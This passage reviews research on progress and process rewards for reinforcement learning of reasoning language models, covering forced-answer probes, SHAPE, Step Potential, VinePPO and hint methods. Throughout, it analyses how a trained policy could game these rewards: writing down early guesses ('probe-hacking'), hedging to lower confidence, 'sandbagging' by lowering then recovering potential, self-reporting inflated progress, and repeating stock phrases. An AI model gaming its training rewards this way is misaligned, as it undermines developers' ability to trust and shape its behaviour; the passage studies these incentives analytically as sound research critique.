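A forced answer is equivalent to a rollout by a prover that must answer immediately from any prefix. Such a prover can't become outdated, but it may miss the value of preparatory steps. In the multiples-of-4 problem, rewriting the sum as 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) raised the policy's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60. If the model can't do the addition without writing out the steps, its forced answer is as likely to be wrong after the rewriting as before. The next step, which does the addition, then gets all the credit.

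Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, insert the words "Final Answer" and an opening answer box after every reasoning step. The model writes five continuations of up to ten tokens. Confidence, C, measures how concentrated the model's predictions are as it writes them. Correctness, P, is the average probability that the model gives to each token of the known answer when the procedure feeds those tokens in. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the potential is

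$$\Phi = 1.5\,P\,C + 0.5\,P - C$$

The potential is 1 when the model is confident in the right answer, −1 when it is confident in a wrong one, and near 0 when it is unsure and assigns little probability to the right answer.

These probes are far less noisy than rollouts. Over 16 repeated probes at the same step, the variance of each signal was at most about 0.004 in any part of a solution, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 for one probe or 0.03 for the average of five. But the probes can still estimate success poorly. Correctness averages the token probabilities, so if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, it comes to 0.63, while the chance of producing the whole answer is 0.08.

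Wu and colleagues compared the potential with a much larger model's labels for the step where each correct solution first established its answer. The potential first exceeded 0.9 at that step in 86% of cases. This supports using it to detect when the model has established its answer, but not to compare small amounts of progress before that.

A second test stopped each solution as soon as its potential exceeded 0.9. Accuracy on 60 competition problems rose from 46.04% to 48.44%, and no solution went on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This shows that some later checking did harm. But the potential depends on the known answer, so the procedure stopped the model exactly when it was right, and a model without the answer key couldn't reproduce the gain this way.

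In training, Wu and colleagues add a bonus based on how much each step changes the potential, and they shrink the outcome credit for steps that come after the potential has passed 0.9. The credit falls to 68% of its full value after one step above that threshold, and to almost half after several. This discourages needless checking after a correct solution. But when the checking turns a right answer into a wrong one, the same rule roughly halves the penalty for the steps that spoiled it, so the bonus for changes in potential has to supply the rest.

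Removing that bonus cut average accuracy on six benchmarks from 63.86% to 62.47%, almost the level of the weaker outcome-only baseline (62.41%). Removing confidence from the potential cut it to 62.43%. Removing the reduction for later steps left accuracy unchanged but made responses about 10% longer.

### Writing down a guess early

A model can exploit forced answers by writing a guess into its reasoning, because it tends to repeat the guess when a probe forces it to answer. Whether this raises its reward depends on what the probe measures.

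Suppose forced answers from a prefix are right with probability p, and the probe measures only correctness. If the model writes down one such answer and every later probe repeats it, the potential becomes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is still p, so committing to a guess gains nothing on average unless the guess is more likely to be right than a forced answer. Training could reward lucky guesses on repeated problems until the model memorises their answers, but outcome rewards carry the same risk.

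In Wu and colleagues' formula, treating correctness as the chance p that a guess is right, full commitment changes the average potential to 2p − 1. Compared with its value at confidence C, this is a change of

$$(1.5\,p - 1)(1 - C)$$

Committing early is therefore worthwhile only when the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, regardless of how confident the model was before. The formula deters wild guesses, which is an advantage over measuring correctness alone.

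It also rewards vagueness. With correctness at 0.1, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the potential from about −0.72 to −0.12, although the model is no closer to the answer. A policy could get this increase by adding a remark that casts doubt on its own work. Wu and colleagues do not report testing either strategy. The trained models became slightly more accurate and wrote fewer reflective steps such as "wait" or "alternatively", so they do not seem to have learned to hedge constantly.

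Feng and colleagues address early guesses, which they call "probe-hacking". They reward only the change in the forced answer's score from before a tool call to after it, so the model earns nothing for a guess that it writes down before the first probe and then keeps.

They tested this with the run that rewarded the sum of the two scores instead. They interpret the fast early rise in that run's curve as evidence of probe-hacking, but the curve shows final-answer accuracy, which an early guess doesn't inflate. The number of responses that stated an answer before the first probe would be more direct evidence.

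They report no test of the opposite strategy, withholding a known answer until after the tool call, which their reward can favour.

The method's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of the same kind. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

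### Solvability by stage

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use forced answers to measure what they call the solvability of a prefix. Their method divides a solution into eight segments (sixteen for the largest model), at points where the model is most uncertain about its next token. At each boundary, the model writes eight forced answers of at most 16 tokens, and the potential Φ is the fraction that are correct. The credit for a segment is

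$$c_k = R + \alpha\left[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A segment that doesn't change the potential loses $(1-\gamma_k)\Phi(s_k)$, which Ai and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". This penalty is close to zero for exploration while the model is far from an answer, and much larger for extra text once the model could already answer correctly.

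A potential estimated from eight forced answers is noisy. When each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two potentials is 0.25, which is larger than with 20 rollouts. Ai and colleagues weight the difference by an α of 0.3, which reduces the error in the credit to 0.075. This low weight makes the noise tolerable, but it also makes progress count for less.

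The penalty can also outweigh real progress. With a factor of 0.7, a segment that raises solvability from 5/8 to 7/8 receives a reward of 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625 = −0.0125. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed when they let the factor fall that low.

The table shows average accuracy and response length for both forced-answer methods. The outcome-only runs use GRPO for SHAPE and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, for Step Potential. The two methods used different benchmarks and training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

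| Method | Model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with progress | Tokens, outcome only | Tokens, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Potential | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.7% | 63.9% | 8,213 | 6,825 |
| Step Potential | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 60.2% | 9,799 | 8,019 |
| Step Potential | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0% | 70.8% | 7,746 | 7,250 |
| SHAPE | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
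| SHAPE | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| SHAPE | Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Step Potential improves accuracy only slightly, and practically not at all on the Llama model. Both methods shorten outputs more consistently, but they also penalise extra text directly, so the shorter outputs don't show that the models learned to recognise progress.

Ai and colleagues tested the measurement more directly by comparing changes in potential with final outcomes over about 410,000 segments from SHAPE's training. If the potential were exactly the policy's chance of success, then among segments starting from similar potentials, a measured gain of 10 percentage points would go with a final success rate about 10 points higher. For segments that started with a potential of 0.25 or less, the success rate was about 6.5 points higher. Forced answers therefore carry information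 about progress but exaggerate its size. Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap. The 6.5-point figure is less certain because the analysis left out segments whose potential dropped from 0.25 to zero.

Ai and colleagues worry about a different kind of gaming, which they call "sandbagging". They attribute it to Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), a method that Qu and colleagues proposed in 2025. In their description, MRT credits a segment with

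$$c_k = R + \alpha\left[R - \Phi(s_k)\right]$$

A correct solution earns more credit for a segment that starts from a low potential. Ai and colleagues argue that a model could therefore earn a larger bonus by first lowering the potential and then recovering. As evidence, they report that the share of segments that lowered the potential jumped several times late in MRT training but fell steadily under SHAPE.

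The formula doesn't support the sandbagging argument. The segment that causes the difficulty gets no credit for lowering the potential, and the segment that follows can't affect the potential it starts from. The subtracted term is a baseline like the one in potential-based shaping under summed credit, so it leaves the average update unchanged. MRT therefore doesn't reward lowering the potential, and it rewards keeping the potential high only through the effect on the final answer. The late jumps are as consistent with this weak incentive as with sandbagging.

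SHAPE rewards a segment for the potential it creates, so an early guess could increase the reward. Suppose forced answers are right 10% of the time, and a rule of thumb gives a guess that is right 30% of the time. Writing the guess down raises the average potential by 0.2. If it also distracts the model and lowers its final success rate from 60% to 50%, then, ignoring length, the reward is 0.50 + 0.2α for the guess and 0.60 for careful work. The guess gets a higher reward only if α is above 0.5.

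Ai and colleagues don't test for early guesses, but they do choose α so that a correct solution always earns more than a wrong one, which they prove holds if α is below 0.5. At α = 0.3, a wrong solution can still keep up to 0.3 of shaping reward, so an approach that reliably gets close to a finished solution can earn more on average than a risky one that rarely succeeds.

### Measures that don't need the answer

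Forced answers measure progress only when the answer is known and short. Many agent tasks, such as booking a trip, have no answer to compare with, so some methods use the model's own judgement instead.

The simplest way to measure an agent's progress is to ask the agent. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agent estimates its progress as it works, and increases in that estimate add to its reward. An agent could therefore raise this measure just by reporting a higher number. The method includes other rewards meant to keep the estimates sensible, such as one for starting at 0 and, in successful attempts, ending at 1. That rule doesn't prevent an agent from reporting steady progress in a failed attempt, though the method's other checks might.

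Another candidate measure of progress is the model's confidence. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) scores a step by the average log-probability that the model gave to its own tokens. Over 8,000 solutions, the resulting rankings of steps matched a PRM's with an nDCG of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random rankings can also score high. If a PRM gives nine steps a score of 0.9 and one step 0.1, a random ranking of all ten has an average nDCG of about 0.97. Confidence is also easy to raise by repeating text, because models assign high probability to repeated text.

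Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive a measure from training that has already taken place. If β is the weight on the usual penalty for straying from a reference model, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Solving for the advantage gives what they call the "progress advantage":

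$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

A step scores well if training made it more probable. Computing the score requires only the probabilities that the models before and after training assign to the same text, with no labels, rollouts or sampling. The formula also holds when the environment responds unpredictably, as when an agent talks to users or calls tools.

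The name is slightly misleading because ordinary progress averages to zero over a policy's own steps, whereas this quantity averages to β times the divergence between the two models, which is never negative. Its total therefore tends to grow with length, and Oh and colleagues offer a per-token average as one alternative. They choose whichever way of combining the token scores works best for each task, which may inflate the results.

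The formula is exact only if training reached the best possible policy. For algorithms that limit each update by clipping instead of using a penalty, Oh and colleagues prove that the trained model stays close to the reference if every probability ratio stays close to 1. Staying close to the reference doesn't make the ratio equal to the advantage. Clipping also limits each update only relative to the previous policy, so many small updates can move the model far from the reference.

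Oh and colleagues tested the measure on five agent benchmarks with four families of models. They used it to choose among eight attempts at a task, to predict failures and to find the step where something went wrong. It outperformed measures of confidence in all three uses, and also outperformed dedicated reward models. The choice of reference matters because general differences in wording dominate the ratio if the reference is too different from the trained model, and the ratio hardly distinguishes good steps from bad if the two are too similar.

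They scored finished attempts, so no policy could exploit the measure. As a training reward, it would reward changes in style as well as in reasoning, because reinforcement learning changes both. Suppose training raised the probability of a stock phrase from 0.005 to 0.5, and of a decisive step from 0.3 to 0.6. The phrase would score β × 4.6 and the decisive step only β × 0.7, so a policy could earn a high reward by repeating the phrase.

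### Comparing wrong solutions only with each other

Another approach limits what process scores can influence, because they are unreliable. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) score whole solutions with a frozen PRM. They then subtract the average score of all the wrong solutions to a problem from the score of each wrong solution to it. Correct solutions keep their full score.

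In the paper's example, the model must find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and answers 3/4, when the right answer is about 0.81. The reasoning is tidy, and the PRM scores it 0.736. Wrong solutions to this problem average 0.643, so this one gets a bonus of only 0.093. The bonuses for wrong solutions average zero, but the PRM can still give the better ones more reward when every attempt fails.

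Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Their argument relies on an identity that holds for all sampled solutions together, but not for the wrong ones alone. For a group of K solutions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i)\right] = K\,\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong}) = -K\,\nabla_\theta P(\text{correct})$$

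Subtracting a positive average from the wrong solutions therefore pushes the policy towards correct answers. In the example, the subtraction acts like an additional outcome reward of about 0.64 times the weight on process scores. This is useful, but part of the benefit may come from this stronger outcome reward.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, with eight attempts per problem, solved 74.9% of the MATH-500 benchmark and 59.0% of a 2023 competition set. Outcome-only training with sixteen attempts reached 69.7% and 52.0%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

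The subtraction cancels the effect of any habit that all the wrong solutions share, but it doesn't stop a new habit from spreading. If one of eight wrong solutions uses a phrase that raises its score by 0.4, that solution gains 0.35 and the other seven lose 0.05 each. Once all eight use the phrase, it earns nothing, but training doesn't push the model to drop it. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues confirmed that a step's score doesn't depend on the text after it, which rules out a different error but not this one. Responses were slightly shorter than without the subtraction, so there is no sign of padding.

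*SCOPE-RL* (2026) goes further and gives wrong answers no process reward, on the grounds that any such reward could encourage short or fluent wrong answers. Its process reward therefore doesn't help on problems that the policy never solves, and neither does the quality score that Zhang and colleagues multiply by the outcome. An earlier training stage, on problems broken into parts, has to help with those.

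### Mixing the two signals

Even an accurate measure of progress can lose its meaning when GRPO combines it with the outcome reward. In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) identify three faults and propose a correction for each.

The first problem arises when process and outcome rewards are added before they are standardised. Suppose outcomes in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and summed process scores have one of 5. After GRPO divides the total by its standard deviation, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is about 0.2, compared with 2 for outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues standardise each signal separately before adding them, and *PAPO* does the same with process and outcome rewards.

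The second fault is that process scores may change at places that don't match the model's decisions. The correction groups neighbouring text with similar scores and gives each group the same credit. The third is that summing scores favours long responses when the scores are positive and short ones when they are negative. The correction is to divide by length, which gives an average. Wang and colleagues report more correct first answers in every setting they tried, covering mathematics and questions that require several facts.

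However, separate standardisation can amplify measurement noise. If every attempt in a group fails and the process scores differ only by sampling error, dividing by their tiny standard deviation enlarges the error to the size of a normal signal. Eight attempts whose scores vary by 0.01 produce credits as large as those from eight attempts whose scores vary by 0.3. This happens on problems the policy never solves, where there is no outcome reward to correct it.

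## Whether progress rewards improve on outcome rewards alone

In the 2024 experiments on Gemma models that introduced progress rewards, they beat outcome rewards by a wide margin. The comparison excluded the compute used to measure progress, and later comparisons by other groups have found smaller gains or none. Meanwhile, outcome rewards alone have produced much stronger models. On problems that a policy never solves, progress rewards can help only if the prover succeeds where the policy fails, and the one direct attempt to use such a prover did not work.

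### A strong model trained without process rewards

The best-known case for outcome rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final result and the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward was not especially sparse for this model. The developers sampled 16 solutions per question, so a question that the model solves 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct solution. The same training did not meaningfully improve AIME results for smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The developers concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

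DeepSeek's developers list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. A small step in general reasoning is hard to define. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, they argue that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra compute and complicates training. They found PRMs useful for re-ranking solutions and guiding search, but judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning to be limited compared with the added compute. They give no figures to support this judgment, and they caution that their failures don't prove that PRMs can't work.

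These objections apply only partly to progress rewards. Measuring progress doesn't require a natural definition of a step, because a developer can split a solution anywhere and measure the chance of success before and after the split. No one has to judge whether the step is correct, either. The reward hacking objection still applies to a learned verifier, but not to rollouts graded by an answer checker.

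DeepSeek's other failed attempt, which is closer to progress rewards, used a value model to predict success from a prefix and guide a tree search. The developers then trained the policy and the value model on the results. A pre-trained value model helped the search, but repeated rounds of training did not keep improving the policy. The developers attribute this to the difficulty of training an accurate value model, and a process advantage verifier is the same kind of model.

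### Learning from totals instead of steps

A theorem by Jia and colleagues also supports the sceptics. It concerns learning from a fixed set of solutions, each labelled only with its total reward. Their procedure fits a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the known totals. It then uses the model to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for step-by-step data.

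Let n be the number of solutions, H the number of steps in each, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model $\hat r$ misjudges the expected reward of a policy π by no more than a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Doubling the number of steps therefore requires at most about eight times as many solutions for the same accuracy. "No harder, up to polynomial factors" means that lacking step rewards multiplies the data requirement by a power of H, not by something exponential in H. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process rewards probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms.

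The coefficient C measures coverage, as in the bound for errors in progress, but here it compares π with the policy that produced the data. For example, a trip might have 20 stages, with a choice of two roads at each stage that both lead to the same next junction. There are more than a million possible routes but only 40 roads. If the driver chooses at random, each road appears in half the trips, so C is at most 2, even though any given route appears less than once in a million trips on average. The theorem's main contribution is to show that it is enough for the data to cover the roads.

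Text allows no such reduction, because once two solutions differ, they never reach the same prefix again. If the policy that produced the data solves a problem with probability p, then C for a policy that always solves it is at least 1/p. So C is at least 200 when p is one in 200, and when p is zero, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Its definition of process data is also narrow, because the theorem requires the step rewards to add up to the total reward. If only the final answer is rewarded, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and process data contains the same information as outcome data. Running a prover 20 times from every prefix collects new outcomes that the original solutions did not contain, and the theorem doesn't show that these are useless.

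It also does not cover a policy that gathers its own data while learning. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than step feedback in some environments. The paper also gives a simpler and more efficient algorithm for deterministic environments, which include text generation.

### Better credit without a prover

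If the weakness lies in the algorithms, a better estimate of each step's credit should help even without a separate prover. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing one part of PPO. Standard PPO uses a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from each prefix. VinePPO instead samples nine rollouts from each prefix with the current policy and uses the fraction that succeed as its estimate.

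Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and tested whether the value network and the rollout estimates could each identify the best one, using 256 rollouts per step as the reference. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance. It also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, where the text differs more from anything seen before, while the rollout estimates became more accurate.

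On GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and several other methods that used the same number of training solutions. That number excludes VinePPO's extra rollouts, but the running-time comparison with PPO includes them.

| Model | Time per update, compared with PPO | Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
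| DeepSeekMath 7B | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO rewards the policy's own progress, so its average update points in the same direction as with outcome reward. Its improvement must therefore come from more accurate credit assignment. If a method changes both the prover and the noise, its gains can come from either change, so they don't by themselves show that rewarding progress under that prover helps.

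Setlur and colleagues argue that measuring progress under a suitable prover brings much larger gains than measuring it under the policy itself. Their evidence is the theorem on good provers, which doesn't hold as stated, and the hidden-sequence task. They did not compare the two approaches by training a language model with each.

Rollouts also take more compute as solutions get longer. If a solution has n steps and the method samples K completions from each prefix, the completions contain roughly nK/2 times as much text as the solution, because the average completion covers half the solution. With nine completions per prefix, the ratio is about 45 for a ten-step solution and 900 for a 200-step one. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems, while Setlur and colleagues capped their solutions at 512 tokens in training. DeepSeek's conclusion about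 compute is therefore more plausible for long reasoning than the VinePPO results suggest.

### The evidence for process advantage verifiers

The hidden-sequence task provides the cleanest evidence for using a separate prover. With a prover of strength 10, the network reached full accuracy in 350 updates, and Setlur and colleagues estimate that this was about ten times as sample-efficient as using outcome reward. They estimated each Q-value from more than 100 rollouts and treated the outcome-only run as one that assigns credit by the policy's own Q-value, so better noise reduction is unlikely to explain the gap. Only provers of middling strength helped, as their account of good provers predicts.

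But the prover in this task is a program that contains the answer, and developers working on hard math problems rarely have such a prover.

Setlur and colleagues ran their main experiments on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both models had already been trained on human-written solutions and then on their own correct solutions. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 points for the larger one. Both models scored more than 7 points higher than with outcome-only training, although the abstract gives a lower figure of over 6. The smaller model passed the best accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many updates, and the larger one showed a similar speed-up.

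According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 points in reinforcement learning.

Training with progress rewards also made the policy's solutions more varied. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training with progress rewards gave a Pass@N more than 7 points higher than outcome-only training for every N up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning, probably because its solutions had become too similar. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to progress rewards giving credit for good steps in failed attempts, which keeps the policy sampling different openings.

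Beam search with the verifiers was 8 to 10 points more accurate than choosing among 128 complete solutions with an outcome reward model. The abstract gives compute savings of 1.5 to 5 times, but the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the 27-billion-parameter one.

Part of the improvement in search comes from judging finished solutions better. For the 9-billion-parameter model, using the effective reward only to re-rank 128 complete solutions gained about 4 points. Adding the prover's progress to beam search reduced the compute needed by a factor of eight compared with using Q-values alone. This is good evidence that progress helps search, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on the same scores.

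### What the Gemma comparison did not control

The sixfold saving counts only the solutions sampled during reinforcement learning. The 2-billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 updates on batches of 32 solutions, or 320,000 solutions in total. If progress rewards matched the final outcome-only result with a sixth as many solutions, they saved about 267,000.

Labelling the data for one verifier took about 6 million rollouts. Most started partway through a solution, so counting each one as half a solution is reasonable. On that estimate, labelling took about 11 times as much sampling as the reward saved. Training a 9-billion-parameter verifier and running it on every step took further compute. Developers might save compute overall if they reused a verifier across many training runs, but Setlur and colleagues did not compare total compute.

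Outcome-only training might have done better with the same budget. The 6 million rollouts could have supplied larger batches, or several attempts at each problem as in GRPO. For comparison, R1-Zero's entire training run used about 5.3 million solutions, though far longer ones.

The outcome-only baseline was REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, with a learned value network to reduce noise. Such networks performed badly in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, so the baseline may have suffered from noisy credit assignment. Setlur and colleagues also tuned the weight on progress, α, on held-out problems but describe no similar tuning for outcome-only training. The tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because most values of α between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement.

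A larger reward is also an unlikely explanation. When the policy is its own prover, progress rewards multiply the average outcome update by 1 + α, but training used Adam, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradient and would cancel most of that increase.

Lower noise is harder to rule out as an explanation. The verifier had averaged over millions of rollouts, whereas the outcome reward came from a single attempt. The best prover for the 2-billion-parameter policy was also a near copy of that policy. A third run that rewarded the policy's own progress, measured equally well, would show how much the choice of prover contributed.

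### Comparisons since 2025

The closest independent test comes from Prakash and Buvanesh, who wrote their own version of progress rewards and compared it with VinePPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The task was to find the right path in star-shaped graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model already did about 20% of the time. All the methods learned the task. VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO, but each update with VinePPO or progress rewards took about five times as long as one with Dr. GRPO. Because the task was easy enough for every method to solve, the test can't show a difference in final accuracy, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gains on MATH.

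The forced-answer methods from 2026 were tested against stronger baselines. Ai and colleagues gained between 2.6 and 3.8 points over GRPO, and Wu and colleagues gained between 0.1 and 1.2 over a refined version of it. These results support rewarding some form of progress. The gains are well below the 7 points Setlur and colleagues reported, but the models, benchmarks and baselines all differ.

Correctness labels have produced an even smaller difference on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. One run used only the answer key. Another also gave each failed attempt up to half a point, based on the estimated share of its steps that came before the first error. This credit can rank the attempts in a group even when all of them fail.

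The run with the answer key alone reached 75.3% on MATH500, and the run with step credit reached 75.7%. That difference is too small to interpret, because evaluating the same trained model twice gave scores almost a point apart, and in a related experiment a random reward improved accuracy by 0.65 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor's step credit also measures the position of an error, not progress under a prover, so the experiment is better evidence about partial credit in general than about process advantage verifiers.

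In robotics, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reports that its form of process reward did better than those proposed for language models. It also notes that progress is hard to measure there, because estimating it takes many attempts from the same state and a robot usually can't be returned to that state at will.

### Problems the policy never solves

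Setlur and colleagues present one result as evidence that progress rewards help with problems beyond the original model's ability. They selected problems that the fine-tuned model had failed to solve with 256 samples. Using only 16 or 32 candidates and a verifier-guided search, the model solved substantially more of these problems after reinforcement learning with progress rewards than after outcome-only training.

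A model can fail a problem 256 times and still have some chance of solving it. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all 256 samples will fail about 8% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 256 attempts on average, they will all fail about 37% of the time. The policy may also have learned useful methods on easier problems and applied them to the hard ones. The result shows a valuable improvement on rarely solved problems, but it doesn't show that progress rewards supplied a signal where success was impossible.

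When the policy's success rate is exactly zero, a Best-of-K prover built from it also has zero success for any K. A different prover can show progress, but the first update still won't raise the policy's success rate, because the first-order improvement multiplies the prover's progress by the policy's own, which is zero at every step. Any benefit has to build up over several updates.

Suppose a solution requires five decisive steps, and the policy takes the right one 1% of the time at each point. Its chance of success is one in ten billion, so outcome reward is useless in practice. But in a batch of 512 attempts, about five will contain the right first step. If the prover succeeds more often after that step, progress rewards train the policy to take it more often. More attempts then reach the second step, where progress rewards can do the same. Once the policy takes each decisive step correctly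 half the time, it solves the problem in about 3% of attempts, which is often enough for training to continue with outcome reward alone.

This requires a prover that responds to each decisive step and a policy that occasionally takes it. In the hidden-sequence task, the prover was designed to respond to these steps, and the starting policy occasionally took them because it had learned from examples that followed the sequence some of the time.

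Prakash and Buvanesh tried to meet these conditions on hard graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, which their model never solved. Their first prover, based on the starting model, failed as often as the policy and gave no signal. They then trained two stronger models. One was trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other was trained on a mixture of both kinds and solved about 85%. They used a Best-of-4 version of each as the prover.

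The provers showed a change in success on about half of the steps in one case and 60% in the other. The policy still stayed at zero, and its responses often filled the available space with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too poorly aligned with the policy.

Two other explanations also fit. If the graphs are equally hard, a model that solves 65% of them in one attempt solves about 98.5% with four independent attempts, and the model that solves 85% solves more than 99.9%. By Setlur and colleagues' account, both models would be too strong with four attempts to distinguish most steps. Some of the measured changes may then have been sampling noise.

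The repetition may also be stalling under single-step credit. With a prover that nearly always succeeds, meaningless text barely changes the chance of success, while ending on a wrong answer drops it from near 1 to 0. If the final step counts in the reward, a policy that never answers correctly gets less for answering than for continuing to write. Summed credit would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the prover's influence, so it wouldn't teach the policy to solve the graph.

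Adding easier graphs to the training data did work, but only if they required the right skill. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When their branches had only two nodes, it could look up the answer without learning to backtrack. Neither mixture helped on the hard graphs, but combining all the available sizes did, so nobody had to identify the useful sizes in advance.

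### Hints and reference solutions

A reference solution is often available even when easier versions of a problem aren't. Several methods use one to give the policy a first success. *QuestA* (2025) adds part of the solution to the question, which can let ordinary sampling find a correct answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with no hint, reveals another segment of the solution whenever every attempt at a problem fails, and removes one whenever an attempt succeeds. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) also increases the hint until an attempt succeeds, and as a last resort gives the model the entire solution to restate in its own words.

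A hint can describe the reasoning instead of giving the opening of the solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a reference solution into a hint of this kind that doesn't reveal the answer. In one example, the problem is to find every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The reference solution rewrites the condition as b + 7 dividing 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. After training, the model solves the problem without the hint.

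A policy that easily writes a correct solution after reading the key idea in a hint may still have almost no chance of producing that idea unaided. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains a separate model to write hints. It rewards hints that produce a mix of successes and failures, and favours those that lead to correct solutions that remain likely without the hint.

These methods use hints to help the policy reach a correct answer, and they still reward the outcome. A different method would give the hint to the prover instead. The policy would see only the original problem, while the prover would use the reference solution to judge whether each step made the rest easier. This would resemble the hidden-sequence task, where the prover also has information that the policy lacks.

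The amount of help would need careful adjustment. A prover with the whole solution could copy the answer, so its success would not show whether the policy had made progress. With a partial hint, the prover could still depend on what the policy had written. Suppose a hinted prover succeeds 10% of the time from the problem alone and 40% after a useful opening. That opening would count as 0.30 of progress even if the policy had never finished the problem. But if the hint follows one particular method, a valid opening that uses another method might lower the prover's chance of success. The policy would then learn to avoid that opening, and at a high α this effect could outweigh the evidence from the policy's own correct answers once it started to find them.
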